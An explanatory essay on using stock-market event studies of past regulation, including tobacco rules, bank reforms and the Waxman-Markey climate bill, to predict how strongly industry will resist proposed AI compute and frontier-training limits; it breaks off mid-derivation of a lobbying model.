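# What Stock Market Reactions to Past Regulation Predict About Resistance to AI Slowdowns

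## What is being predicted, and from what

When a government announces a restriction on an industry, share prices in that industry often move within a day or two. In an event study, economists use the size of that movement to estimate how much investors expect the restriction to cost each firm. They have applied this method to cigarette rules, bank reforms, drug price controls and climate laws. Most of those cases are old enough that we can see how hard the firms fought the restriction and whether it survived.

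In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for developers to improve their models more slowly. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to pause the most advanced AI development, according to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026). Congress had until then done little to restrain the industry, so evidence of how companies would respond to a real slowdown has to come mostly from other industries.

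The prediction depends on whether larger losses, concentrated in fewer firms, led to more lobbying in the past, and whether the restrictions that caused such losses turned out weaker or shorter-lived than the rest. If both are true, the fall in share prices on the day a government announces an AI limit is an early measure of the resistance to come. If not, the fall measures only what investors fear.

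### From an announcement to an outcome

The reasoning has four steps:

1. An announcement changes what investors expect the government to do.
2. Share prices adjust by the loss that investors now expect.
3. Firms decide how much to spend on resisting.
4. The restriction ends up blocked, diluted, delayed, reversed or kept.

Stock prices respond only to news, so if investors already think a rule is nearly certain, its formal adoption will barely move the shares of a firm that stands to lose billions. To estimate the full loss, researchers therefore have to divide the observed fall by how much the announcement raised the rule's probability.

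Share prices also reflect investors' guesses about politics. Suppose a rule would cut a firm's value by 10 percent, but investors expect the firm's lobbyists to halve that loss. The shares then fall by about 5 percent, even if the announcement is a complete surprise. A small fall can mean that the rule is harmless or that investors don't expect it to last. This makes it harder to link measured losses to outcomes, because rules that investors expect to fail will show small losses.

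Firms resist regulation by lobbying, which in the strict sense means paying people to persuade legislators and officials. They also donate to campaigns, sue, advertise and threaten to move abroad. Researchers mostly measure lobbying spending, which federal law has required American firms to report since the 1990s.

The five outcomes, with an example of each:

- Blocked: the government never adopts the restriction. The Waxman-Markey bill to cap US greenhouse gas emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and never came to a vote in the Senate.
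- Diluted: the government adopts a weaker version. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted banks out of hedge funds; the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let them keep stakes worth up to three percent of their core capital.
- Delayed: the government postpones it. Congress ordered picture warnings for cigarette packs in 2009, and after lawsuits from tobacco companies American packs still had none a decade later.
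- Reversed: the government adopts it and later withdraws it. Australia began charging large emitters for their carbon in 2012 and repealed the charge in 2014.
- Kept: the restriction stays in force. The United States has banned cigarette advertising on television and radio since 1971.

One restriction can go through several of these outcomes. The Volcker rule also took effect later than planned, and regulators loosened it again in 2019 and 2020, though its core survives. So a restriction's label depends partly on when somebody assigns it. A restriction's defeat also isn't proof that lobbying caused it, since elections, recessions and courts can end rules too.

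### Why concentrated losses should matter

The standard argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all of them are rational and would gain. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including the members who contributed nothing. Each member of a large group therefore does best by letting others contribute, and the campaign never happens unless somebody compels members to join in or offers them a separate reward for doing so.

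Small groups can escape the free-rider problem. In *collective action*, an entry for an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) gives the example of two large firms that share an interest equally. Each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, which may be reason enough to pay. In a group of ten identical members, each would get a tenth of the benefit, and in a group of a million, a millionth. The incentive disappears long before a group reaches a million members.

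Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 billion, and a $5 million campaign would lower the rule's chance of adoption by one percentage point. The campaign is then worth $100 million to the industry. A firm that bears 40 percent of the loss would gain $40 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. If 10,000 firms shared the loss equally, each would gain $10,000, and none would pay for the campaign alone.

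Now suppose the rule would benefit the public by $20 billion, or $200 for each of 100 million people. A campaign for the rule, with the same price and effect, would be worth $2 to each person. The rule does twice as much good as harm, but only the big firm that opposes it has a reason to pay for a campaign.

In general, a firm has reason to pay for a campaign on its own when

*s* × *q* × *L* > *c*

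where *L* is the industry's total loss, *s* is the firm's share of it, *q* is the amount by which the campaign lowers the chance of adoption, and *c* is what the campaign costs. Size and concentration multiply each other. A huge loss spread thinly over thousands of firms may produce no lobbying at all, and so may a small loss that lands on one firm.

The formula also suggests that the member with the most at stake will buy as much lobbying as suits its own interests, and the others will benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The trade associations of his day fit this pattern fairly well. Of 421 associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and in almost half of all trade associations a handful of members bore nearly 50 percent of the cost.

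Olson qualified the argument by noting that an industry is strong on matters particular to itself, because it is normally the only organized group involved. It is much weaker on questions that divide the whole nation, where it faces unions and other large organizations. His example was the National Association of Manufacturers. A few very large companies funded it, and it spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics but failed to stop the measures it opposed. It therefore matters whether an AI slowdown would be an industry question or a national one. Few people outside the business care much about the licensing terms for a type of chip, but a ban on superintelligence could become an election issue.

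In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler extended this reasoning to what governments do in *The theory of economic regulation*. He treated regulation as something industries buy. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both in return for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products or help fixing prices. By his figures, the quotas that then limited oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. He thought voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but no such vote took place, and few people had reason to study the matter. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine about competition and regulation, credits Olson with the idea that compact producer groups win contests over regulation.

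Stigler wrote mainly about industries that want regulation, but his account also covers people whom a rule would hurt. He argued that if they can organize easily, they will make the rule harder to pass and "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation". These correspond to three of the five outcomes above (diluted, delayed and blocked).

He had a little evidence for it. Among the occupations he studied, only veterinarians had a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, who would have to pay more if the state restricted who could practice. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later than other states. He admitted that the rest of his licensing statistics were shaky, and more than half of the estimated effects were not significant. He suggested that more concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign, but only as a plausible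 conjecture.

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, gave the theory its mathematical form in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). His regulator sets a price *p* so as to maximize political support *M*(*p*, *π*). Support falls when consumers pay more and rises with the producers' profit *π*, which itself depends on the price. At the best price for the regulator, the support lost by raising the price slightly equals the support gained from the extra profit:

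−*M*ₚ = *M*π × d*π*/d*p*

Here *M*ₚ is the change in support from a slightly higher price, and *M*π is the change from slightly higher profit. Since a higher price always loses the regulator some support from consumers, the left side is above zero, so profit must still be rising with price at the price the regulator chooses. The industry gets a price above the competitive level but below the one that would maximize its profit.

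In Peltzman's model, a politician who gains public support for a strict rule on an industry but loses support from its firms will tend to tighten the rule until going further would lose as much support as it gains. If the firms face larger losses and are better organized, the rule will be weaker, but only in extreme cases will there be no rule. Costly restrictions should therefore most often be weakened.

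Stigler's version was more absolute. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it operates primarily for their benefit. A critical reassessment on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, though it still calls the article worth reading. Peltzman later proposed a milder wording, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). Political scientists tested Olson's argument on the political activity of businesses, where it should work best, and also found less support for it than its fame would suggest.

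Rules can also help some of the firms they bind. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman's examples are that large companies can afford to meet the requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that the costs of the Dodd-Frank reforms led many smaller banks to exit. In such cases, the shares of established firms may rise when the rule is announced, and those firms may lobby to keep it. An industry-wide average would hide these gains, which is a reason to look at losses firm by firm.

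### What a slowdown of AI would restrict

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use, supplied by thousands of specialized chips in data centers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a developer allocates its compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. A training run produces a model by having a program adjust billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time.

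A compute threshold is a number of computing operations above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take over 300 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 12 days.

People who talk about slowing AI down may mean any of four things. Two of them are compute limits, which restrict the chips or the data centers that supply computation. The United States, for example, has required licenses since 2022 for exports of advanced AI chips to China. A government could limit data centers by, for example, refusing them building permits or connections to the power grid.

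The other two kinds are frontier-training limits, which restrict the development of the most capable models. The first limits training itself. The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. A ban on training above a compute threshold is also this kind of limit, even though the threshold is measured in computation.

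The last kind limits the pace of capability gains, as Amodei asked for, and needs some measure of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. As the measure, they favor perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A limit on perplexity alone would leave developers free to keep improving models through reinforcement learning.

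The pace of AI progress can likewise change without a matching change in compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. If that is right, a cap on chips could cost chip makers a lot of money and slow AI progress less than intended. Share prices can help estimate the loss to shareholders, but not the effect on AI progress.

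Stock market reactions are more useful for predicting resistance to some limits than to others. A limit on chips would first affect the companies that design and make them, and the largest of those have been publicly traded for years. A limit on training would first affect AI developers, and an event study can detect their losses only if they, or companies with large stakes in them, are publicly traded. Vague proposals are also hard for investors to price. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the OpenAI post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

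AI also differs from most of the older cases because some of the firms facing the limits are asking for them. Cappelletti describes President Trump as resisting calls for more oversight, at odds with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI. Stigler's theory suggests that leading developers want rules to hold back their rivals, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. A developer that slows down alone also loses ground to the others. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a limit that bound every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Chip makers don't have this reason to welcome a shared limit, which would reduce the number of training chips that all of their largest customers need at once.

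## How event studies measure the cost of a restriction

Firms that oppose a rule tend to exaggerate what it will cost them, and the rule's supporters tend to exaggerate its benefits. Investors have a financial incentive to estimate both accurately. In 1981 the economist G. William Schwert showed how to use their trades to measure the effects of regulation. Lee's *Incorporating Market Reactions into Agency Rulemaking* (2019) traces the practice to Schwert's article. The reasoning, as Lee sets it out, is that an unexpected change in regulation immediately moves share prices by an unbiased estimate of the change in the firm's future cash flows. Many researchers have since followed Schwert's suggestion, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*.

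The economist James Dolley used a simple event study in 1933 to examine 95 stock splits, and Eugene Fama and three colleagues gave the method roughly its present form in 1969. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers with event-study results in five leading finance and business journals between 1974 and 2000. Most of the difficulties below are therefore familiar, and researchers agree fairly well on how to handle them, but studies of regulation face nearly all of them at once.

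### From a share price to an abnormal return

A researcher first finds the day investors learned the news, then chooses the event window. The window usually includes the day after the announcement because some announcements come after the stock market has closed (MacKinlay 1997, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*).

Next, the researcher needs an estimate of what the shares would have done without the news. Most studies get it from the market model:

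*R* = *a* + *b* × *R*ₘ + *e*

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day, *R*ₘ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, and *e* is the part of the share's return that the index doesn't explain. The researcher fits *a* and *b* to earlier returns, typically over 120 to 250 trading days that end before the event window opens, because including the event days would let the reaction distort the estimate of normal behavior. Under least squares, the usual method, *b* is the covariance of the share's returns with the market's, divided by the variance of the market's returns, and *a* is the share's average return minus *b* times the market's average.

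Take a firm worth $100 billion with *a* = 0.02 percent and *b* = 1.2, so that its shares tend to move 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent. A government proposes a restriction on the firm's main product on a Tuesday:

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | −1.00% | −1.18% | −3.78% | −2.60% |
| Wednesday | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.22% | −0.40% |

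The predicted return is *a* + *b* × *R*ₘ, and the abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one. Adding the abnormal returns for the two days gives a cumulative abnormal return of −3 percent. The researcher multiplies this by the firm's value before the window opened to get a loss of $3 billion.

Shares also move every day for reasons nobody can identify. To check whether the fall is larger than this ordinary noise, the researcher divides the cumulative abnormal return by σ√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of *e* in the earlier period and *n* is the number of days in the window. With a σ of 2 percent, which MacKinlay uses for a one-day window, σ√*n* is 2.8 percent for two days and the ratio is about −1.1. By convention, the result is significant only if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so a $3 billion loss in a single firm could easily be chance.

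Researchers get around this by averaging over many firms. MacKinlay calculated how often the test would detect a true effect of 1 percent on a single day: 8 percent of the time with one firm, 61 percent with 20 firms, and 94 percent with 50. With monthly instead of daily returns, the test would detect the effect 12 percent of the time with 50 firms.

The method works well with enough events. MacKinlay applied it to 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones index, grouping them by how far earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. On the day of the announcement, the stocks of firms with good news returned 0.97 percentage points more than the market model predicted, and those of firms with bad news returned 0.68 points less. Both differences were more than six standard errors from zero. Stocks of firms whose earnings were close to the forecast barely moved.

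When a restriction falls on only three or four firms, an event study has far fewer stock returns to average. The method is therefore least precise in the concentrated cases where Olson's argument predicts the most resistance, and it can reliably detect losses there only if they are large.

### From the change in probability to the full loss

The $3 billion in the example reflects only the rise in the rule's probability, so it understates what the rule itself would cost. If *L* is the loss from a rule that is certain to take effect, a rise in its probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ should lower the firm's value by (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*. Turning this around gives the correction:

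implied full loss = observed loss / change in probability

Suppose the announcement raised the rule's probability from 10 to 40 percent. The implied full loss is then $3 billion / 0.30 = $10 billion. Without any threat of the rule, the firm would be worth $101 billion. A 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion lowers that to $100 billion, the firm's value before the announcement, and a 40 percent chance lowers it to $97 billion. If the rule became certain, the firm would be worth $91 billion.

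The estimate of the full loss depends heavily on the probabilities. If the rule's chances had risen only to 25 percent, the same fall in the shares would imply a full loss of $20 billion, and if they had risen to 70 percent, $5 billion. Dividing by a small change in probability also magnifies the noise. The standard error of the two-day loss was about $2.8 billion, so the standard error of the full loss is $9.4 billion, almost as large as the $10 billion estimate. The estimate is also for the rule investors expect, which may be weaker than the one the government proposed.

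Most event studies of regulation have no good measure of the probabilities, so researchers estimate them by reading newspapers of the time. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, propose taking the probabilities from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 40 cents, traders put the chance at about 40 percent.

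Their main example is the 2004 US presidential election. On the afternoon of election day, leaked exit polls suggested John Kerry was ahead. George W. Bush's chances on the prediction market dropped by about 30 percentage points, and S&P 500 futures, which trade outside the stock exchange's hours, fell 0.7 percent. This implies that the futures would have fallen 2.3 percent if a Kerry victory had gone from impossible to certain. As the real results came in that night, Bush's chances rose 65 percentage points and the futures gained 1.3 percent, which implies a similar effect of 2.0 percent.

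They then used every half hour of the night by fitting

Δ*S* = α + β × Δ*p* + ε

where Δ*S* is the change in the index, Δ*p* is the change in Bush's probability, and β is the effect of going from no chance to certainty. The estimate was 2.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.5. The same equation works for a restriction, with the firm's abnormal return on the left and the change in the rule's probability on the right. Each bit of news about the rule becomes a small event study of its own, and a researcher no longer needs to pick one announcement. Traders have bet on regulation in this way, including on the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009.

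Snowberg and his colleagues also calculated what a researcher might have concluded without the prediction market. They tried three plausible starting times, three plausible ending times and three guesses at Bush's chances beforehand (30, 50 and 90 percent). The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5 to +12.8 percent. Only one matched the 2.1 percent from the prediction market, and several had the wrong sign.

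Averaging over many events doesn't necessarily correct for bad guesses about how likely each one was. An earlier study of presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 assumed that each was an even contest, and found no significant difference between the market's reactions to Republican and Democratic victories. Snowberg and colleagues put the effect at 1.3 percent under that assumption, with a standard error of 0.9. When they instead used odds from the betting markets of the time, the effect rose to 3.0 percent and became significant. Errors in the probabilities tend to pull the estimate toward zero, so a study that guesses them badly will tend to understate what rules cost.

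Estimates based on prediction markets can also mislead when something else affects both the odds and share prices. Over the whole 2004 campaign, Bush's odds and the stock market tended to rise together because a strong economy helped both. A researcher who used all those months would credit Bush with raising share prices by as much as 24 percent. The same error could occur with AI, since a serious accident involving a model would make a restriction more likely and would also hurt the developer through lawsuits and lost customers. A researcher who simply compared share prices with the restriction's odds would attribute the whole loss to the restriction. Researchers can avoid this error by using moments when only the restriction's chances changed, such as a close vote or a court decision.

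### Where the estimates go wrong

Investors have often heard about a rule before the government announces it. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined 20 major changes in regulation since 1887, using announcement dates from standard sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. He found that stock-return tests had very little ability to detect the effects of regulation, even with daily data, and that investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements.

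Earnings news leaks too, though companies publish it on a schedule. In MacKinlay's sample, firms with good news gained about 1.0 percent beyond the market's movement in the 20 trading days before the announcement, as much as they gained on the day itself. Starting the window earlier would capture the earlier gain, but every extra day adds noise.

Event studies usually work better when they focus on real surprises. In August 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that would let large shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. Business groups sued, and on October 4 the SEC unexpectedly suspended the rule. The companies most exposed to it lost value that day, which suggests that investors had liked it. Lee compares four studies of this rule. The two that focused on surprises found that shareholders valued the rule. The other two, which used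 ten and seventeen dates, including official announcements, reached different conclusions. Lee attributes the disagreement mainly to the choice of dates. The SEC had consulted the affected companies all along, so an official announcement might have raised or lowered investors' expectations.

A bill goes through committees, votes and amendments, and each may change its chance of passing by a few percentage points. For this reason, MacKinlay counts regulation among the less successful applications of event studies. He cites a study of merger rules by Katherine Schipper and Rex Thompson, who looked for dates when the chance of new rules had changed and found mostly insignificant effects. Their result could mean that the rules cost little, or that no single date brought enough news for an effect to be detected.

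The remedy is to add up the market's reactions at each step. Suppose the chance that the rule in the example passes rises from 10 percent to 40, falls to 25 after a bad committee hearing, and reaches 100 when the rule passes. The firm loses $3 billion, regains $1.5 billion and then loses $7.5 billion. The total loss is $9 billion for a rise of 90 points, which again implies a full loss of $10 billion. Wilf, a political scientist, applied this approach to Basel III, an international agreement on bank regulation. Reactions differed among the five events she studied, but US banks' shares fell on net. Andriosopoulos, Chan and colleagues, in *Wealth and Risk Implications of the Dodd-Frank Act*, likewise measured reactions to several legislative events, not only to the final law.

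A researcher who looks at only one step can even get the sign wrong. Lee gives the example of an agency that promises a governance rule, which investors welcome, and then proposes a milder one than they had hoped. The shares fall on the day of the proposal, although investors still think the rule is worth having. Similarly, a restriction that turns out milder than investors feared can raise the share prices of the firms it will hurt.

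Other news around the same time can distort an event study's estimate. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld resigned the day after the 2006 congressional elections. Snowberg and colleagues calculate that a conventional study might find that the Democrats' victory in the House lowered the S&P 500 by over 2 percent if the study's window closed before his resignation, or raised it by over 2 percent if the window closed afterward. Using the prediction market, they found no significant effect.

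A shorter window reduces the risk. Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used prices from within the trading day to study the Federal Reserve's rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. Kothari and Warner consider short-window results quite reliable, but warn that results from windows of a year or more require great caution, because small errors in the predicted return add up.

Another remedy is to compare the affected firms with similar firms that the rule doesn't affect, since general news should move both groups. Greenstone et al. (2006) did this for a 1964 law that extended financial disclosure requirements to companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Compared with similar companies already subject to the requirements, the newly covered ones gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent, or $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. Investors saw the rule as a benefit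 to shareholders, even though it burdened managers. In a more recent example, *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value* reports that firms in the most regulated industries earned about 4 percent higher cumulative abnormal returns in the ten trading days after Donald Trump's election in 2016.

The comparison can't detect an effect that both groups share. When Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001 and gave the Democrats control of the Senate, companies linked to the Democrats gained relative to those linked to the Republicans. As Snowberg and colleagues point out, that result could occur whether all shares rose or all fell.

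A restriction hits a whole industry on the same day, and firms in an industry share much of their other news too, so 20 chip companies provide far less evidence than 20 independent firms would. If the firm in the example were one of 20 independent firms that each fell 3 percent over two days, the standard error of the average would be 0.63 percent, and the fall would be highly significant at 4.7 standard errors. If the firms' abnormal returns had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the standard error would be 1.6 percent, and the same fall would be 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance.

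The simplest remedy is to treat the firms as one portfolio and see how much its abnormal return varied on ordinary days. This measure of noise already includes the movements the firms share. Kothari and Warner note that shares often become more volatile around an important event, so ordinary days may understate the noise and make the result look more significant than it is. A second remedy estimates all the firms' returns jointly, with an extra term in each equation for the event days. *The Event Study Methodology since 1969* (Binder 1998) reviews this approach, and Andriosopoulos and colleagues used it for Dodd-Frank. It can detect the effects of a rule that helps some firms and hurts others, which would cancel out in a portfolio. But MacKinlay warns that such tests often have little power to detect effects of a realistic size.

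**Firms that move the index.** The market model assumes that news about a rule does not move the index. Suppose instead that the affected firms make up 30 percent of the index, each has a *b* of 1.2, and the announcement lowers each firm's share price by 5 percent. Even if no other share moves, the index falls by 1.5 percent. The model therefore predicts a fall of 1.8 percent for each affected firm. The estimated abnormal return is then only −3.2 percent, which understates the loss by more than a third.

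This was a minor problem with cigarette makers, but it is a serious one with AI because a few very large technology companies account for much of the value of the main American indices. It affects any interpretation of the November 2026 sell-off. A researcher can use an index that excludes the affected firms, or one from a country where they have little weight, but then has to estimate *a* and *b* again with the new index.

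Competitors can cause the same distortion. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 when it announced delays to its next generation of chips, while shares in its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted an industry index that included it, so Intel's loss would have looked larger than it was. When news moves rivals in the same direction, the method understates the effect. For example, when US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in 2021, shares also rose in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug.

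The affected firms may be in different industries. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Johannesson and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis without the affected peers, with a different index, or with intraday prices, to see whether the estimate changes much.

### What share prices leave out

If a rule mainly affects a private company, the researcher has to look at listed firms that own part of it, supply it or buy from it, and their losses may be much smaller than the company's or a poor guide to them. Share prices also don't reflect losses to workers who lose their jobs or customers who pay more. If a firm can pass a rule's cost on to its customers, its share price may hardly move.

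Share prices also leave out benefits to the public, such as fewer deaths from smoking. Lee notes that when a rule is meant to serve a social purpose at companies' expense, a flat or positive market reaction may mean the rule is too lenient. Large shareholder losses alone are therefore not an argument against a restriction.

These gaps matter less for predicting resistance than for judging whether a rule is worthwhile. A listed firm's managers decide how much to spend on lobbying, and they care about something close to their shareholders' loss. But the groups that share prices leave out still have votes, and some have unions or trade associations. If an AI restriction put thousands of data center construction workers out of work, they might press Congress to lift it, and share prices would not have measured their stake.

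## The Waxman-Markey climate bill, from expected losses to lobbying to defeat

To learn whether the dollar losses estimated in event studies predict resistance, researchers have to link them to what firms spent on lobbying and to what became of the rule. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) did this in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* for the Waxman-Markey bill, the closest the United States has come to a national cap on greenhouse gases. They calculated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, though some steps in that calculation are much better supported than others.

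### The bill and its defeat

The American Clean Energy and Security Act is known as Waxman-Markey after the two House Democrats who wrote it, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have created a cap-and-trade system that started in 2012 and eventually covered 85 percent of the sectors that emit greenhouse gases. Emissions under the cap would have had to fall 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020, 42 percent by 2030 and 83 percent by 2050. Each year the government would have issued permits up to the cap, and every covered company would have needed enough permits to match its emissions. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply could have sold their spare permits to companies that couldn't.

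Much of the bargaining was over who would get free permits. President Obama had pledged to fund tax cuts for working families with the revenue from permits. In Hill Heat's *Rep. Doyle Says Waxman-Markey Will Give Away Most Permits*, Democratic congressman Mike Doyle said the government would give away the majority at first. The House Energy and Commerce Committee used permits for particular industries and districts to "patch together a Democratic majority", according to a *New York Times* report quoted by The Daily Signal. Over the life of the bill, 60 percent of permits would have been free.

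The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. No cap-and-trade bill had ever passed either chamber. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Their prospects improved in November, when the Republican Lindsey Graham joined the effort, but then steadily worsened. The United Nations climate talks in Copenhagen ended in December without a binding agreement. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won Ted Kennedy's former Massachusetts seat, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. Graham withdrew his support in April, and on July 22 the Senate gave up on passing a comparable bill.

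### Valuing firms under a law that never passed

The bill never took effect, so nobody could observe what a company was worth under it. Nor could anyone observe what the company was worth without the bill, since investors always gave it some chance of passing. Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, got around both problems with a contract on Intrade, an online betting exchange, that paid out if a federal cap-and-trade system became law by the end of 2010. For each listed firm, he ran the regression that Snowberg and colleagues had used for the 2004 election, replacing the index with the share's two-day return and adding a term for its normal return. The coefficient on the contract's price, γ, is the change in the firm's value if the bill went from impossible to certain.

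The normal return was harder to estimate than usual because news about an economy-wide carbon cap could move the market index itself. Meng therefore tried several benchmarks, some built only from companies in industries with low carbon emissions. Depending on the benchmark, the bill would have cost listed firms between $120 billion and $190 billion. The estimates averaged $150 billion, or roughly 1 percent of the firms' total value. A simpler calculation using only the five days with the biggest political news gave $160 billion, though with a wide margin of error.

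Within manufacturing, industries that emitted more carbon per dollar of output lost more, as one would expect from a carbon cap. But Meng also found large, statistically significant losses in finance, real estate and accommodation, which burn little fuel, while the losses in mining and utilities were large but not significant. Some of the estimated losses may therefore reflect general economic news that happened to move with the bill's odds.

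The better evidence that investors were pricing this particular bill comes from its rule for free permits. Manufacturers in industries exposed to foreign trade would get free permits if their industry spent more than 5 percent of the value of its shipments on energy, and none under that rule if it spent less. An industry at 5.5 percent is otherwise much like one at 4.5 percent, so any gap between their share prices should reflect the value of the permits. *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost* (Meng 2016) found that the bill would have raised the value of firms just above the threshold by 7 to 9 percentage points relative to firms just below it. The gap opened in early 2009, peaked around the House vote and closed as the bill died. Tests at false thresholds of 3, 4, 6 and 7 percent found no significant gap. The estimate varies with how many firms around the threshold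 are included, and it loses significance in a few versions.

Meng inferred from the size of the gap that investors expected a permit to cost between $5 and $18 a ton in 2015. The economic models cited in the debate averaged about $21, and privately funded models gave higher figures than those with academic or government funding. If Meng is right, investors expected the bill to cost less than the forecasts its opponents often quoted.

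### Who lobbied, and how much

American lobbyists must file reports naming the client, the issues and the amount paid. Meng searched these reports for the numbers of Waxman-Markey and related bills and found 459 firms that had lobbied on them, 234 of which were listed on a stock exchange. His sample included more than 5,000 listed firms, so fewer than one in twenty lobbied on a bill that he estimated would cost shareholders $150 billion. This is roughly what we would expect from Olson's free-rider argument. But trade associations and advocacy groups accounted for only about 5 percent of the spending. Firms mostly paid for their own lobbying, perhaps because many of the benefits they wanted, such as free permits for their own industry, would not go to every firm.

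Meng and Rode's 2019 article uses lobbying records from mid-2009 to the end of 2010, according to *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a page by Meng's research group, emLab. Companies spent over $700 million on the bill, about 14 percent of all recorded lobbying spending at the time. Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that no other policy attracted as much between 2000 and 2016.

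McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, lists the biggest spenders on each side:

| Stood to lose | $ million | Stood to gain | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx | 35.8 | General Electric | 53.7 |
| Boeing | 27.7 | PG&E | 49.7 |
| American Electric Power | 14.1 | Chevron | 18.0 |
| Prudential Financial | 12.7 | | |
| United Parcel Service | 11.3 | | |
| Marathon Oil | 9.6 | | |
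| Duke Energy | 9.6 | | |
| Walmart | 9.3 | | |
| Ford | 9.1 | | |

These twelve firms spent about $261 million on lobbying, more than a third of the total, even though the cap would have affected almost every industry.

Companies that stood to gain from the bill also lobbied heavily. General Electric sold wind turbines, for example, and any firm that expected more free permits than it needed could profit from the cap. Firms spent more on lobbying the more they stood to gain or lose. As a group, those that stood to gain outspent those that stood to lose, according to the University of Chicago, where Rode works. Environmental groups spent a record $22.4 million on federal lobbying in 2009, while the fossil fuel industry spent almost eight times as much, according to *Oh Yeah, That's Why the Climate Bill Failed*, a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

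### From spending to 13 points

Meng and Rode concluded that lobbying hurt the bill's chances, even if the winners spent more, because they estimated that a dollar from a loser changed the odds more than a dollar from a winner. Their model combines a contest between firms that lobby with a standard account of how firms behave under cap-and-trade.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how spending can reveal effectiveness. Suppose a firm would lose *V* if the bill passed, and that spending *x* lowers the bill's chance by *a* × *x*ᵇ, with *b* between 0 and 1 so that each extra dollar does less than the one before. The firm will keep spending until the last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected loss:

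*a* × *b* × *x*ᵇ⁻¹ × *V* = 1

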